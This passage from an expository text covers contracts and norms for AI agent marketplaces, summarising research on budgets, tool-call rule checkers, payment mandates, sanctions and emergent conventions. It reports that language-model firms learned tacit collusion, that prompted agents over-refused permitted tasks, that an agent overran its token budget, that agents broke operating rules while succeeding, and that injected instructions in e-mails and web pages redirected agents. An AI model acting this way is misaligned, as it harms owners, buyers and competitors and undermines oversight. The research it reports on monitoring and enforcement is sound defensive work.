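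The penalty applies only to a provider that openly leaves the contract. A provider can avoid it by staying and working carelessly, so the buyer still has to make payment depend on the result.

### Waiting for the other side to leave

Agents may not leave a contract as soon as leaving becomes profitable, because each would rather have the other leave first and pay the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser give an example in which a buyer might later find the same work elsewhere at any price from 0 to 100, and the provider might find another job paying anything from 0 to 110, with all amounts equally likely. Without a contract, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the provider expects to earn 55. No binding price can satisfy both, since the buyer won't pay more than 50 and the provider won't accept less than 55.

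Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.50, with a penalty of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the provider, and the provider has to decide first whether to leave. The buyer will leave if it finds a price below 22.50, which happens 22.5% of the time. A provider that ignored this possibility would leave for any job paying more than 72.50. But if the provider stays and the buyer leaves, the provider receives 30 and can still take the other job. It therefore leaves for a job that pays *b* only if

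*b* − 20 > 0.225(*b* + 30) + 0.775 × 52.50

This condition holds when *b* is above about 87. For offers between 72.50 and 87, the provider stays in the contract, hoping that the buyer will leave. Even so, both sides do better than without a contract. The buyer's expected cost falls from 50 to 45.80, and the provider's expected income rises from 55 to 61.70.

Sandholm and Lesser proved that levelled commitment can also improve on a binding contract that both sides would accept. This holds if the buyer might find a price below what the provider expects to earn elsewhere, or the provider might find a job that pays more than the buyer expects to pay elsewhere. The gain is only an average, since sometimes the party that leaves gains less than the other loses, and sometimes both stay although both would be better off if one left.

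The example fixes who decides first, but Sandholm and Zhou (1999) found in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* that different procedures for leaving give the same expected total if the parties choose the best price and penalties for each. The result doesn't hold for agents that dislike or seek risk. Lesser (2011) later studied agents that negotiate the penalty as well as the price.

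An exit option also saves computation. With levelled commitment, a transport centre like those in Sandholm's TRACONET could bid on a rough estimate, calculate the cost properly after winning, and pay to leave if the job turned out unprofitable.

### Budgets that agents pass on

An owner may also want to limit what its agents can spend. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two of four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Nobody had set a budget or a stopping condition.

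Ye and Tan propose a contract with seven parts, which they write as *C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ):

| Part | What it specifies | Example for a report |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | Acceptable inputs | A topic and a list of questions |
| *O* | Form and minimum quality of the output | A text with sources |
| *S* | Skills and tools the agent may use | Web search, but no payments |
| *R* | Resources it may consume | 100,000 tokens and 20 searches |
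| *T* | Start and duration | Two hours from activation |
| Φ | Conditions for success, with weights | All questions answered |
| Ψ | Conditions that end the contract regardless of success | Budget used up or owner cancels |

A contract begins as a draft and becomes active once the necessary resources are available. It then ends when the agent fulfils it by meeting enough of the success conditions, violates it by exceeding a limit, or runs out of time, or when the contract is cancelled from outside.

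An agent can also delegate part of its work and budget to other agents. Ye and Tan require that the budgets it hands out add up to no more than its own. For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens could keep 10,000 in reserve and give three workers 30,000 each. If one worker finishes after using 20,000, its remaining 10,000 returns to the pool, and the first agent has 20,000 available for the other two. The same rule applies when workers delegate to other agents, so delegation can't increase the total budget.

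This limit is hard to enforce because a monitor usually receives the token count only after the model has finished its answer. The monitor can then block the next call, but it can't undo one that has already gone over the budget. Ye and Tan therefore also tell agents how much of their budget is left, although models sometimes ignore this information.

They tested the framework in four small experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models.

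| Task | Compared conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it | At most 50,000 tokens and three rounds, or no token limit and six rounds | Average use fell from 34,606 to 3,461 tokens; success fell from 60.0% to 52.9% |
| 50 research topics, with a team of three agents | Budgets and tool limits, or no limits | Allocated budgets never exceeded the total; quality varied less |
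| 50 logic puzzles | Three settings with different reasoning effort and time limits | Success of 70%, 76% and 86%, rising with effort and time |
| 24 crisis messages | A quality threshold and round limit, or neither | 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality |

The token budget probably contributed little to the large saving in the programming experiment, because agents under contract used 3,461 tokens on average, far below their limit of 50,000. The lower limit on rounds and the reminders about the budget are more likely causes, but Ye and Tan did not test either one separately. They also report that all eight major agent frameworks they reviewed already let users limit rounds.

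Agents solved 37 problems with a contract and 42 without one. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems the experiment could easily have missed a real loss in success rate. The agents without a contract used about 436,000 extra tokens for each extra problem they solved.

In the research experiment, "zero violations" refers only to how the agents divided up the budget. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. A single failure in the team without limits also caused much of the difference in report consistency. In the puzzle experiment, agents ran out of time on 26% of puzzles in the least successful setting and 10% in the most successful. This 16-point difference is as large as the difference in success rates, so the shorter time limit may explain the difference in success just as well as lower reasoning effort does.

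The experiments suggest that limits can stop runaway agents, as they did in the research experiment. They don't show that the seven-part contract works better than a simple limit on rounds. None of the agents had separate owners or a reason to evade the rules.

A spending limit also can't make a provider work carefully. In the running example, a limit of 15 would rule out careful work, which costs 20, and a limit of 25 would allow it but wouldn't reward it.

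### Conditions on tool calls

A spending cap doesn't prevent an agent from making a forbidden payment that is below the cap. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that checks each tool call against written conditions before the tool runs. It uses assume-guarantee contracts from engineering, which state what a component must do as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. For example, a shop's agent might have to keep refunds within an authorised limit, on the assumption that the shop's policy service supplies valid information about that limit. If the service supplies bad information, the result doesn't count as a violation by the agent.

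In one of their examples, the agent has to obtain approval before making a refund, and no refund may exceed $42. In temporal logic, which describes the order of events, this can be written as

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

The first part forbids refunds until approval has occurred, and the second must hold throughout the session. ContrAgent turns such formulas into finite-state machines that follow the agent's tool calls. If an agent with approval tries to refund $50, the system blocks the call and tells the agent which contract it would have broken. A duty to do something later, such as sending a confirmation after each refund, stays open until the session ends.

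Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with other ways of enforcing customer-service rules in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Completed permitted tasks | Blocked forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
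| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Prompting and the second model made agents safer mainly by making them refuse too much. With the weaker Flash-Lite model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45% for prompting but stayed at 98% for ContrAgent. ContrAgent's completion of permitted tasks still fell from 90% to 68%, because the contracts couldn't make the weaker model more capable.

A check on tool calls also can't prevent harm that doesn't involve a suspicious call. Xiao and colleagues replayed attacks in which someone had hidden instructions in an e-mail or web page that the agent would read. The contracts reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the agent put the attacker's text in its reply. The replays also used the benchmark's information about which recipients were legitimate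 for each task, and an owner might not have that information in practice.

An agent can also reach the right outcome while breaking the rules. On another set of customer-service tasks, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area, but it broke at least one rule on every one of those tasks. The main reason was a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude broke in nearly all of its successful runs. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four successful and compliant attempts rose to between 19% and 59%.

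These tests are better evidence that contracts can be enforced than that owners can write them easily, because a language model helped draft the conditions and people inspected them before use. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of its software, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

### Signed permission to pay

When an agent buys from another firm, the seller cannot use the owner's private spending limit to confirm that the agent is authorized to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with "mandates", digital records that are cryptographically signed so that any later change can be detected.

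Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets authentication standards, says a mandate is "open" at the start of a purchase and records the user's goals and limits, such as a budget and the permitted means of payment. Once the agent and the seller finalise the checkout, the mandate becomes "closed" and authorises a specific amount for that checkout. According to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu's guide to the standard (2026), a checkout mandate covers the items and a payment mandate covers the payment.

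In the running example, the buyer's owner could sign an open mandate for one report at a price of up to 40. If the agent agreed to pay 37.50, the closed mandate would authorise that amount. The mandate would not authorise a payment of 45. It also would not show that the report was correct, so a contract that pays only for correct reports would need a separate check.

The first version of AP2 used an "intent mandate" for the user's conditions and a "cart mandate" for approval of the exact items. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that version 0.2 added support for purchases an agent makes on its own under instructions the user approved in advance. Google explained in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it gave the protocol away so that no single platform would control it.

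Work on a common standard continues. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that in April the Alliance set up one group for agent authentication and another for payments, and that Mastercard contributed its system for verifying what a user intended. Adoption seems limited so far. Lumar's *AP2* (2026), a software vendor's guide last checked in July, classes the protocol as "early pilots" and notes the lack of independent measurements.

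### When the terms leave something out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover every circumstance that matters to the parties. Most contracts are incomplete, largely because it is impractical to list every future event. A missing term can do more harm than a badly set payment.

Suppose the provider in the running example can sell the buyer's question to a competitor for 10, which would cost the buyer 40. The buyer has promised 37.50 for a correct report and has not mentioned confidentiality. A provider that cares only about profit will sell the question. It may still write a careful report and collect its payment, but the buyer's expected gain falls from 56.25 to 16.25.

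A buyer that foresees the problem can refuse to pay whenever it discovers a leak. If it discovers one leak in four, the payment *s* must make careful, confidential work at least as profitable as cheap work combined with a leak:

0.9*s* − 20 ≥ 0.75 × 0.5*s* − 5 + 10

The smallest sufficient payment is 47.62. It also deters the provider from leaking while working carefully. The buyer then pays 42.86 on average and gains 47.14, about 9 less than if leaks were impossible but about 31 more than if it had left the term out.

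Missing terms also limit automatic checks. Xiao and colleagues used a deterministic checker to apply their contracts to 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken customer-service rules, and it detected violations in 75.1% of them. Giving the checker perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%. They attribute the missed violations mostly to rules that the contracts did not cover.

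The parties can renegotiate when they discover a gap in the contract, but by then one of them may have the stronger position. Suppose the buyer realises halfway through that it needs another section. The original provider could add it at a cost of 5, while a new provider would have to study the material first and would charge 20, so the original provider can ask for almost 20. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The buyer could fix the price of extra sections in advance, but only if it expected to need them.

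A levelled commitment contract would let the buyer pay a penalty and leave, which limits what the provider can demand. But it wouldn't get the missing section written or undo a leak. For problems that nobody foresaw, the parties need a default rule outside the contract, such as a marketplace norm that providers keep customers' questions confidential.

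## Norms: obligations, prohibitions and their enforcement

A confidentiality norm applies to every provider in a marketplace, even if an individual contract doesn't mention it. Some norms arise unplanned as agents deal with one another, but designers can write others that software applies automatically. Designers can make breaches impossible or punish them afterwards. Punishment works only if somebody detects the breach and the agent responsible has something to lose.

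### The parts of a norm

In the running example, a provider can sell the buyer's question to a competitor for 10, which costs the buyer 40. A norm against this could have five parts:

| Part | Confidentiality norm |
|---|---|
| Addressee | Every provider in the marketplace |
| Condition | The provider has received a client's data, and the client has not consented to disclosure |
| Forbidden act | Passing the data to a third agent |
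| Deadline | One year after the provider receives the data |
| Sanction | A fine of 50 |

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes norms with conditions, deadlines and sanctions as a reasonable compromise, because they can express a lot and software can still reason about them easily. The deadline of an obligation is the latest time the agent can do what the norm requires, while that of a prohibition is the date the ban ends.

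Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, present a programming language for such norms. In a notation close to theirs, the confidentiality norm becomes:

```
norm confidentiality: received(P, Data, Buyer)
   -> prohibition(P, not consent(Buyer, Data), passed_on(P, Data), '365 days')
   if unfulfilled: leak_fine(P).

sanction-rule leak_fine(P): not court_order(P) -> sanction(P, fine(50)).
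```

The norm becomes active when any provider P receives data from a buyer, and it stays active for a year unless the buyer consents to disclosure. If P passes the data on, the sanction rule imposes a fine of 50, except when a court ordered the disclosure.

Yan and colleagues separate sanctions from norms because the right response to a breach can depend on the circumstances. In their example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. A rule imposes a fine if Alice is late, except in an emergency. Another norm obliges a second agent, Bob, to apply the fine within two seconds, and the system removes Bob if this doesn't happen. Enforcement may need its own norm because the agent responsible for it can fail to act.

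The designer also has to choose a default for acts that no norm mentions. *Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, describes a permissive default, under which agents may do whatever no norm forbids, and a strict one, under which they may do only what some norm permits. The confidentiality norm forbids passing data on but doesn't mention keeping a copy, so a provider may keep one and train its own models on it under the permissive default but not under the strict one.

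### What counts as a breach

Before software can apply a norm, it has to recognise the forbidden act. To do this, designers use "counts-as" rules, which give an event or thing a meaning within an institution. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of money. Centuries ago only coins of certain metals counted as money, later some people's promissory notes did too, and today most money is data in a computer.

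Bulling and Dastani, in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, write norms as a pair of such rules. For parking, they are:

{car parked, not paid} ⇒ {parking violation}

{parking violation} ⇒ {fine of 50 euros}

The confidentiality norm fits the same pattern, with "data passed on" and "no consent" on the left of the top line, but the marketplace still has to define "passed on". A provider that runs on another company's language model has to send that company the client's question. If this counts as passing data to a third agent, most providers will break the norm on every job. If it never counts, a competitor could pose as a model supplier and buy questions openly. The marketplace might therefore publish a list of approved suppliers. It would also need a rule for summaries, since a competitor may learn as much from a summary as from the question.

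### Preventing breaches or punishing them

Regimentation makes a forbidden act impossible, while enforcement leaves it possible but attaches a sanction. Noriega and colleagues use a bank to show where each can work. The bank can stop an account from going below zero because it controls the record of the balance. It can't stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, so it has to prohibit this with a rule and penalise violations.

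| | Regimentation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Control of every channel through which the act could happen | A way to detect breaches, identify the agent and impose a loss |
| What it costs | Building the barrier, and less freedom for agents | Monitoring, disputes and false accusations |
| What it rules out | All breaches, along with justified exceptions | Nothing in advance, so some breaches still do harm |

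The checks on tool calls described in the previous section are a form of regimentation. They work because an owner controls the software through which its agent calls tools, but a marketplace doesn't control a provider's private e-mail. To regiment confidentiality, the marketplace could require providers to work inside a sealed environment on its computers, from which they can send only the finished report to the buyer. Providers couldn't then use their own databases or subcontractors, and some would probably stay away.

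*The Uses of Norms*, by Singh, Arrott and colleagues, combines the two approaches in a design for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $400 million American project through which research institutions share sensors and data. A "guard" blocks acts that aren't permitted. A "monitor" lets participants act as they choose, detects breaches and reports them to the organisation where they occurred. Singh and colleagues consider the guard workable for participants that aren't autonomous, which leaves the monitor for independent institutions.

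The choice between preventing a violation and penalizing it afterward also depends on the kind of harm. If a report arrives a day late, a payment from the provider may fully compensate the buyer. But once a competitor has learned the buyer's question, a fine can't undo the leak, so there is a stronger case for preventing leaks than for preventing delays.

### Electronic institutions

Electronic institutions take regimentation furthest. Esteva and colleagues developed them by generalising from fish-market auctions. As Artikis and Pitt explain in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, an agent can communicate only in a role, such as buyer or auctioneer. Each activity takes place in a "scene", a finite-state machine that determines which role can send which message at each stage. A map of the scenes specifies which scene an agent can enter next and under what conditions. In one auction house, software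 go-betweens called "interagents" blocked any forbidden act by a buyer or seller.

A marketplace for reports could have separate scenes for bidding, delivery and payment. A provider could not enter the payment scene before submitting a file, and a buyer could not leave it without paying. The institution would guarantee the order of events, but not that the provider had worked carefully on the file. It also could not control a sale of the buyer's question by e-mail, because that would happen outside every scene.

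A later version of electronic institutions added norms that agents could break. For example, the winner of an auction might have to pay before the auctioneer closed it or owe a penalty. Artikis and Pitt argue that it is rarely desirable to rely only on blocking forbidden actions (regimentation), because a rigid system may discourage agents from joining and a faulty blocking device may still let breaches through.

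Designers can check an institution for conflicting norms before opening it. However, the running time of one such tool grows exponentially with the number of variables in the norms, so the tool may be unusable for large institutions.

### Social laws fixed at design time

Yoram Moses, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied what they called social laws, restrictions that a designer imposes before any agent starts to act. A social law lists actions and the conditions under which each is forbidden. One of their applications was robots moving around a grid, where a law might forbid westward moves in even rows and eastward moves in odd rows so that no two robots in the same row could meet head-on.

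A ban on all movement would also prevent collisions, but the robots could not do their work. A useful law must therefore keep the system in acceptable states and leave every agent a permitted way to reach its legitimate goals as long as the others obey.

Good laws are hard to compute because there are so many candidates, and for each one the designer has to check what every agent can still achieve. If a designer could forbid or allow each of 20 combinations of action and situation, there would be more than a million possible laws, and each further combination would double the number. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz narrowed the search by asking for laws that forbid as little as possible, or that are simple enough for agents to learn quickly. These aims can conflict, since a law such as "only one robot may move at a time" is simple but forbids far more than necessary.

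Social laws suit a company that programs all its own robots. As Artikis and Pitt point out, the approach assumes that every agent complies and includes no response to one that doesn't. In a marketplace where providers gain from leaks, the designer must also choose a sanction.

### How large the fine must be

Suppose the marketplace detects one leak in five and fines the provider each time it detects one. A provider that leaks gains 10 and expects to pay a fifth of the fine, so the fine must be at least 10 / 0.2 = 50 to offset the gain. This assumes that the provider keeps the 10 even if the marketplace catches it, is risk neutral and has nothing else to lose.

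Now suppose the provider has deposited only 30 with the marketplace, which can't reach the provider's other assets. A fine above 30 deters no more than a fine of 30, so the marketplace has to detect at least one in three leaks (10 / 30) to deter them.

False accusations weaken deterrence, because a provider that may have to pay anyway has less to gain from complying. If *g* is the gain from a breach, *p* the chance that a guilty provider has to pay and *q* the chance that an innocent one does, the fine *F* must satisfy:

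*F* ≥ *g* / (*p* − *q*)

| Guilty providers fined | Innocent providers fined | Smallest sufficient fine | Innocent provider's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| 33.3% | 0% | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | 5% | 66.67 | 3.33 |
| 38.3% | 5% | 30 | 1.50 |

Honest providers have to recover the 3.33. In an auction where they all face the same risk, each would add it to its bid, so buyers would pay for the marketplace's mistakes.

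Raising the fine is usually cheaper than detecting more breaches, but it does more harm to each provider fined by mistake. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that agents need institutions that make sanctions understandable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, not simply more punishment. The arithmetic supports making sanctions reversible. If appeals cleared half of the innocent providers and none of the guilty ones, the necessary fine would fall from 66.67 to 57.14, and an innocent provider's average loss would fall from 3.33 to 1.43.

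Noriega and colleagues distinguish sanctions that compensate the victim from those that deter future breaches. A sanction that does one may fail to do the other. If a provider had to pay the buyer 40 for each detected leak, that buyer would recover its loss. But because only one leak in five is detected, the provider would expect to pay only 8 per leak and would still gain 2, and the other four injured buyers would receive nothing.

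### Who monitors, and what they can see

A central component can monitor all the agents, some agents can police the others, or agents can monitor one another. Central monitoring is simpler, but it needs many resources in a large system. Agents that monitor may also have their own goals. A provider that reports a rival's leak may want to help the buyer or to remove a competitor, and it may overlook leaks by its partners.

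Breaches of obligations are usually easier to detect than breaches of prohibitions. A provider that delivered a report on time has every reason to produce the receipt, but nobody can produce a receipt for never having sold a question. Noriega and colleagues note that detecting forbidden acts requires monitoring everywhere they could happen. Even then, the agent linked to a breach may not be to blame, for example if a thief stole the data from the provider's computer.

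A monitor is imperfect in a more basic sense if it cannot distinguish between two different courses of events. For example, the marketplace can read messages on its own platform but not the provider's private e-mail, so it cannot tell whether the provider kept the question confidential or sold it by e-mail.

The marketplace could respond by gathering more information or by weakening the norm until it can detect every remaining breach, an approach that Alechina, Dastani and Logan studied in 2014. For example, it might narrow the ban on providers passing client data to third agents so that it covers only transfers made through the platform. It could then enforce the norm perfectly, but providers who sold the data by e-mail would no longer violate it.

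Another solution is to replace the prohibition with an obligation that providers can prove they have met. For example, a provider might have to keep the data in a storage service that records every access, and hand over the record after delivery. This norm is stricter than the original in one respect, because a provider can break it without leaking anything. It still doesn't prevent every leak, since a provider with legitimate access can copy what it reads.

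### Paying agents to check one another

*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in which agents can earn tokens, a currency valid only inside the system, by checking one another's posts. Some posts break a norm, for example by including a copyrighted image. Agents want to publish posts, and each post costs one token. An agent that volunteers to check a post earns tokens only if it finds and can prove a breach. If 5% of posts break the norm by accident, the reward is 20 tokens, so one check earns one token on average.

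Alechina and colleagues keep the number of tokens constant by having agents pay one another. An agent that posts pays its token to a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the successful checker. If too many tokens were in circulation, agents would have no need to earn more by checking, and if there were too few, many could not afford to post.

If breaches are accidental and there are enough patient agents, the system has an equilibrium in which agents check every post. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens quickly became stable.

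Perfect enforcement is impossible if agents break the norm deliberately. If checkers caught every breach, agents would stop trying to break the norm, so checkers would find nothing and earn nothing. They would then stop checking and merely claim they had, and breaches would become profitable again.

Alechina and colleagues therefore have the system request checks on only some posts, which it chooses after they are submitted. If a permitted post is worth 1 to its author and a forbidden one is worth κ, the right probability of a check is 1 − 1/κ. For a forbidden post worth 4, this is 75%. Its author has a one-in-four chance of gaining 4, which on average equals the certain gain of 1 from a permitted post. The reward for checkers then determines how common breaches are. To limit breaches to 2% of posts, the system pays 50 tokens for each breach a checker finds.

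The system discards forbidden posts, so it doesn't need fines. This works even on an agent that would leave to avoid a fine and return under a new name. But someone must be able to check the act before it takes effect and easily prove a breach. A private sale of client data can't be checked beforehand or easily proved.

### How an agent decides whether to comply

All the calculations above assume an agent that weighs its gain from a breach against the expected sanction. Yan and colleagues review software designs for agents that decide in other ways. Some designs remove every plan that would break a norm before the agent chooses among the rest. Others choose the plan that breaks norms least seriously. In a design called BOID, a fixed order settles conflicts between the agent's obligations and its desires, so the agent leaks for profit only when it wants the money and its desires come first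 in that order.

Fagundes and colleagues designed agents that weigh the expected sanction for a breach against the gain. Each agent estimates the probability that the monitor will detect the breach and multiplies it by the sanction. If one leak in five is detected, a provider that would gain between 8 and 12 from a leak will leak when the fine is 40 and comply when it is 60.

Some providers comply with a norm regardless of the fine, while others comply only if the fine makes a violation unprofitable, and a marketplace can't tell them apart. A fine high enough to deter the second group also makes false accusations expensive for providers that would have complied anyway. With a lower fine, the marketplace relies on most providers complying regardless.

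### Norms as mechanism design

Bulling and Dastani treat choosing norms as a problem of mechanism design, the study in economics of which rules lead self-interested parties to a desired outcome. The designer first lists the preferences that the agents might have and the behaviour that would be acceptable in each case. A set of norms "implements" this behaviour if, for all the listed preferences, every Nash equilibrium is acceptable. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its plan while the others keep theirs.

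If the marketplace detects one leak in five, a fine of 50 deters providers that would each gain less than 10 from a leak. To deter a provider that could gain 25, the fine must be more than 125. Bulling and Dastani's model instead assumes that the system detects every breach and applies the sanction at once.

In an example from Bulling and Dastani, two agents each show heads or tails, and the designer wants to prevent the state that results when they show different sides. With one set of preferences, both agents want to show different sides, and without norms they do so in every equilibrium. Bulling and Dastani class the resulting state as a violation and add a sanction that changes one of the facts in it. Under their definitions, the agents can then no longer choose different sides, so the rule works as regimentation even though it has the form of a sanction. All the remaining equilibria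 are acceptable.

Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that norms in their model can steer agents in almost any direction, because a sanction can change any fact agents care about. They suggest limiting which facts norms can change. For instance, a marketplace can change how much of a provider's deposit it returns, but not how much a competitor will pay for a client's question.

Even checking whether a given set of norms works is hard. For every joint plan with an unacceptable outcome, the designer has to show that some agent would gain by departing from it. Finding out whether any suitable set exists also requires searching through the possible sets. Bulling and Dastani proved that checking a set is Π₂ᴾ-complete and that deciding whether one exists is Σ₃ᴾ-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder than any in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer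 can verify quickly. A later journal article, *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016), describes the complexity as high but in line with that of related problems. Testing a handful of candidate norms on a small model of the marketplace may still be practical.

### Written rules with and without sanctions

Agents built on language models can read a norm in plain English. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents also need sanctions, using simulated markets with two competing firms, each run by a language model. In every round, the firms chose how much of several products to make, and prices fell as output rose. Lin and colleagues (2024) had found that language models in such markets learned to divide the products between them, which keeps prices higher by reducing competition for each product. The models did this although they couldn't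 communicate directly and nobody had told them to collude.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a ban. In the third, a public document set out the rules, the penalties and how a firm could return to good standing. A program called the Oracle looked for signs of collusion in the public market results, and another called the Controller imposed the penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed the firms' decisions directly, so this was enforcement rather than regimentation.

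Half of the runs without rules ended in severe collusion, compared with 5.6% (five of 90) of the runs with penalties. The average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. The runs covered six pairings of models, three of them between different models, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a single model.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalties, because the arrangement with penalties also added monitoring and a public record. The Oracle and the collusion score also both relied on market results, so firms may have learned to avoid the patterns the Oracle could detect, and both could have missed some forms of collusion.

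Written rules can still be useful. In the customer-service tests in the previous section, agents blocked far more forbidden tasks when their prompts contained the rules. Those agents had little to gain by breaking the rules, whereas collusion raised the firms' profits. A written norm may be enough when an agent loses nothing by complying, but may fail when breaking it helps the agent reach the goal its owner has set.

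*House Rules* gives further evidence that the wording of a prompt can matter less than the rules of the market around it. In its simulation, language-model agents play poker and buy and sell program code. Agents given the same prompt to cooperate made 12.2 purchases in three hours when the market had public reviews and 2.5 when it didn't. The comparison involved no fines, so it doesn't show that sanctions affect behaviour.

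### When a fine reaches nobody

A provider's agent may exist for only one job. By the time the marketplace discovers a leak, the agent may have shut down with no money in its account, and its owner may have started another under a new name. A fine can then neither compensate the buyer nor change the agent's later decisions. The threat of a fine might have influenced the agent before the leak, but only if it expected to still be running when the fine was due.

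Noriega and colleagues place responsibility on the principal when an agent represents a person or firm. They compare the agent to an accountant who prepares a business's tax filing. The business owner answers to the government for the filing, unless the accountant has broken the profession's rules. Similarly, the provider's owner would pay for a leak, which would give the owner a reason to choose the agent carefully and restrict what it can do. If a fault in the agent's software caused the leak, the owner might be able to recover the money from the developer.

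The marketplace can hold owners responsible only if it can trace each agent to its owner. Even then, an owner could put each agent under a separate company that has no assets. A deposit avoids this problem because the marketplace already holds the money, but it makes entry harder for honest newcomers. At a detection rate of one in five, each newcomer would have to deposit 50.

The marketplace can require a smaller deposit if it also holds back the payment for the report and cancels that payment when it detects a leak. Under the contract that pays 37.50 for a correct report, a provider that works cheaply expects to receive 18.75, so a deposit of 31.25 would bring the total it stands to lose to 50. The same deposit would also deter a careful provider, which expects to receive 33.75 and so has more to lose.

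If neither the agent nor its owner can pay, the buyer bears the loss of 40 unless the marketplace covers it. A good argument for making the marketplace pay is that it decides which agents to admit and how closely to monitor them. But if it owed compensation only for leaks it detected itself, it would save money by looking less carefully, so buyers would need to be able to bring their own evidence to someone independent of the marketplace. For data too valuable for any available deposit to protect, the sealed environment is safer because it doesn't depend on finding anyone who can pay.

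## Where norms come from and how they change

In the previous section, the marketplace wrote the confidentiality norm and imposed it on every provider. Agents can also agree on a norm, for example by voting, and some norms arise from repeated dealings without anyone proposing them.

A designer can word a norm precisely and introduce it at once. But designers often fix norms before a system opens, and Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019) point out in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* that designers may have to redesign every agent when circumstances change. A vote lets members change a rule themselves, provided enough of them agree. Emergent norms need neither a designer nor a vote, but Haynes, Luck and colleagues, in *Engineering the emergence of norms*, describe three weaknesses they take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: members may disagree about what an unwritten norm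 requires, such norms change slowly, and nobody has the job of enforcing them.

Haynes and colleagues also distinguish norms from conventions, which carry no sanctions. An agent that departs from a convention faces only the natural consequences, such as a partner failing to understand it.

### How one of two options takes over

Suppose buyers and providers can exchange reports in either of two equally good file formats, A and B. When two agents interact, each gains 1 if they use the same format and nothing otherwise. In each round, every agent meets three random partners and then adopts the format most of them used.

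If 55% of a large population starts with A, the chance that at least two of an agent's three partners use A is

0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 57%

The same calculation gives 61% after the second round, 74% after the fourth and more than 99% after the eighth. If B had started slightly ahead, B would have won instead. Once a convention has won, it needs no enforcement, because an agent that switches alone can no longer exchange reports with anyone.

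Morris-Martin and colleagues describe simulations by Sen and Airiau in which several options gave agents equal rewards, and each became the convention about equally often. In similar work by Hu and Leung, small communities each settled on their own option, and no convention spread to the whole population.

### Naming conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a game of this kind with language models. They paired 24 agents at random, and each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters as a "name". Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its own last five meetings. The prompt did not mention a wider population, so agents had no reason to seek a common name beyond the current pair.

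Populations of agents running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a single letter by about the 15th round, while those running on Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also converged, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

Some letters won much more often than others, partly because individual agents preferred certain letters from the start. When the whole alphabet was available, for example, they overwhelmingly chose A. But a bias also developed among agents that had none at first. In a game with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, which is indistinguishable from an even split. By the third meeting, this had risen to 56.3%.

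The difference came from how the agents responded to failure. An agent that had failed to match twice, most recently with a partner that said M, chose M 85% of the time. In the reverse case, where the latest partner had said Q, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this grow the same way as the 55% lead for format A. A developer who tested one agent on its first choice would therefore not learn which convention a population was likely to adopt.

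Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other name, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The number depended on the model and on which name was in use. One committed agent in 48 (2%) was enough in a Llama 3 population, while a Llama 2 population switched only when 67% of its agents were committed to the new name. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker name even without any committed agents. The comparison between models is rough, since the Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings rather than five. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

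Every population ran on a single model. In a marketplace where most providers used the same model, a few agents might be able to change a weak convention, either to improve it or exploit it.

### Why a tempting act needs punishment

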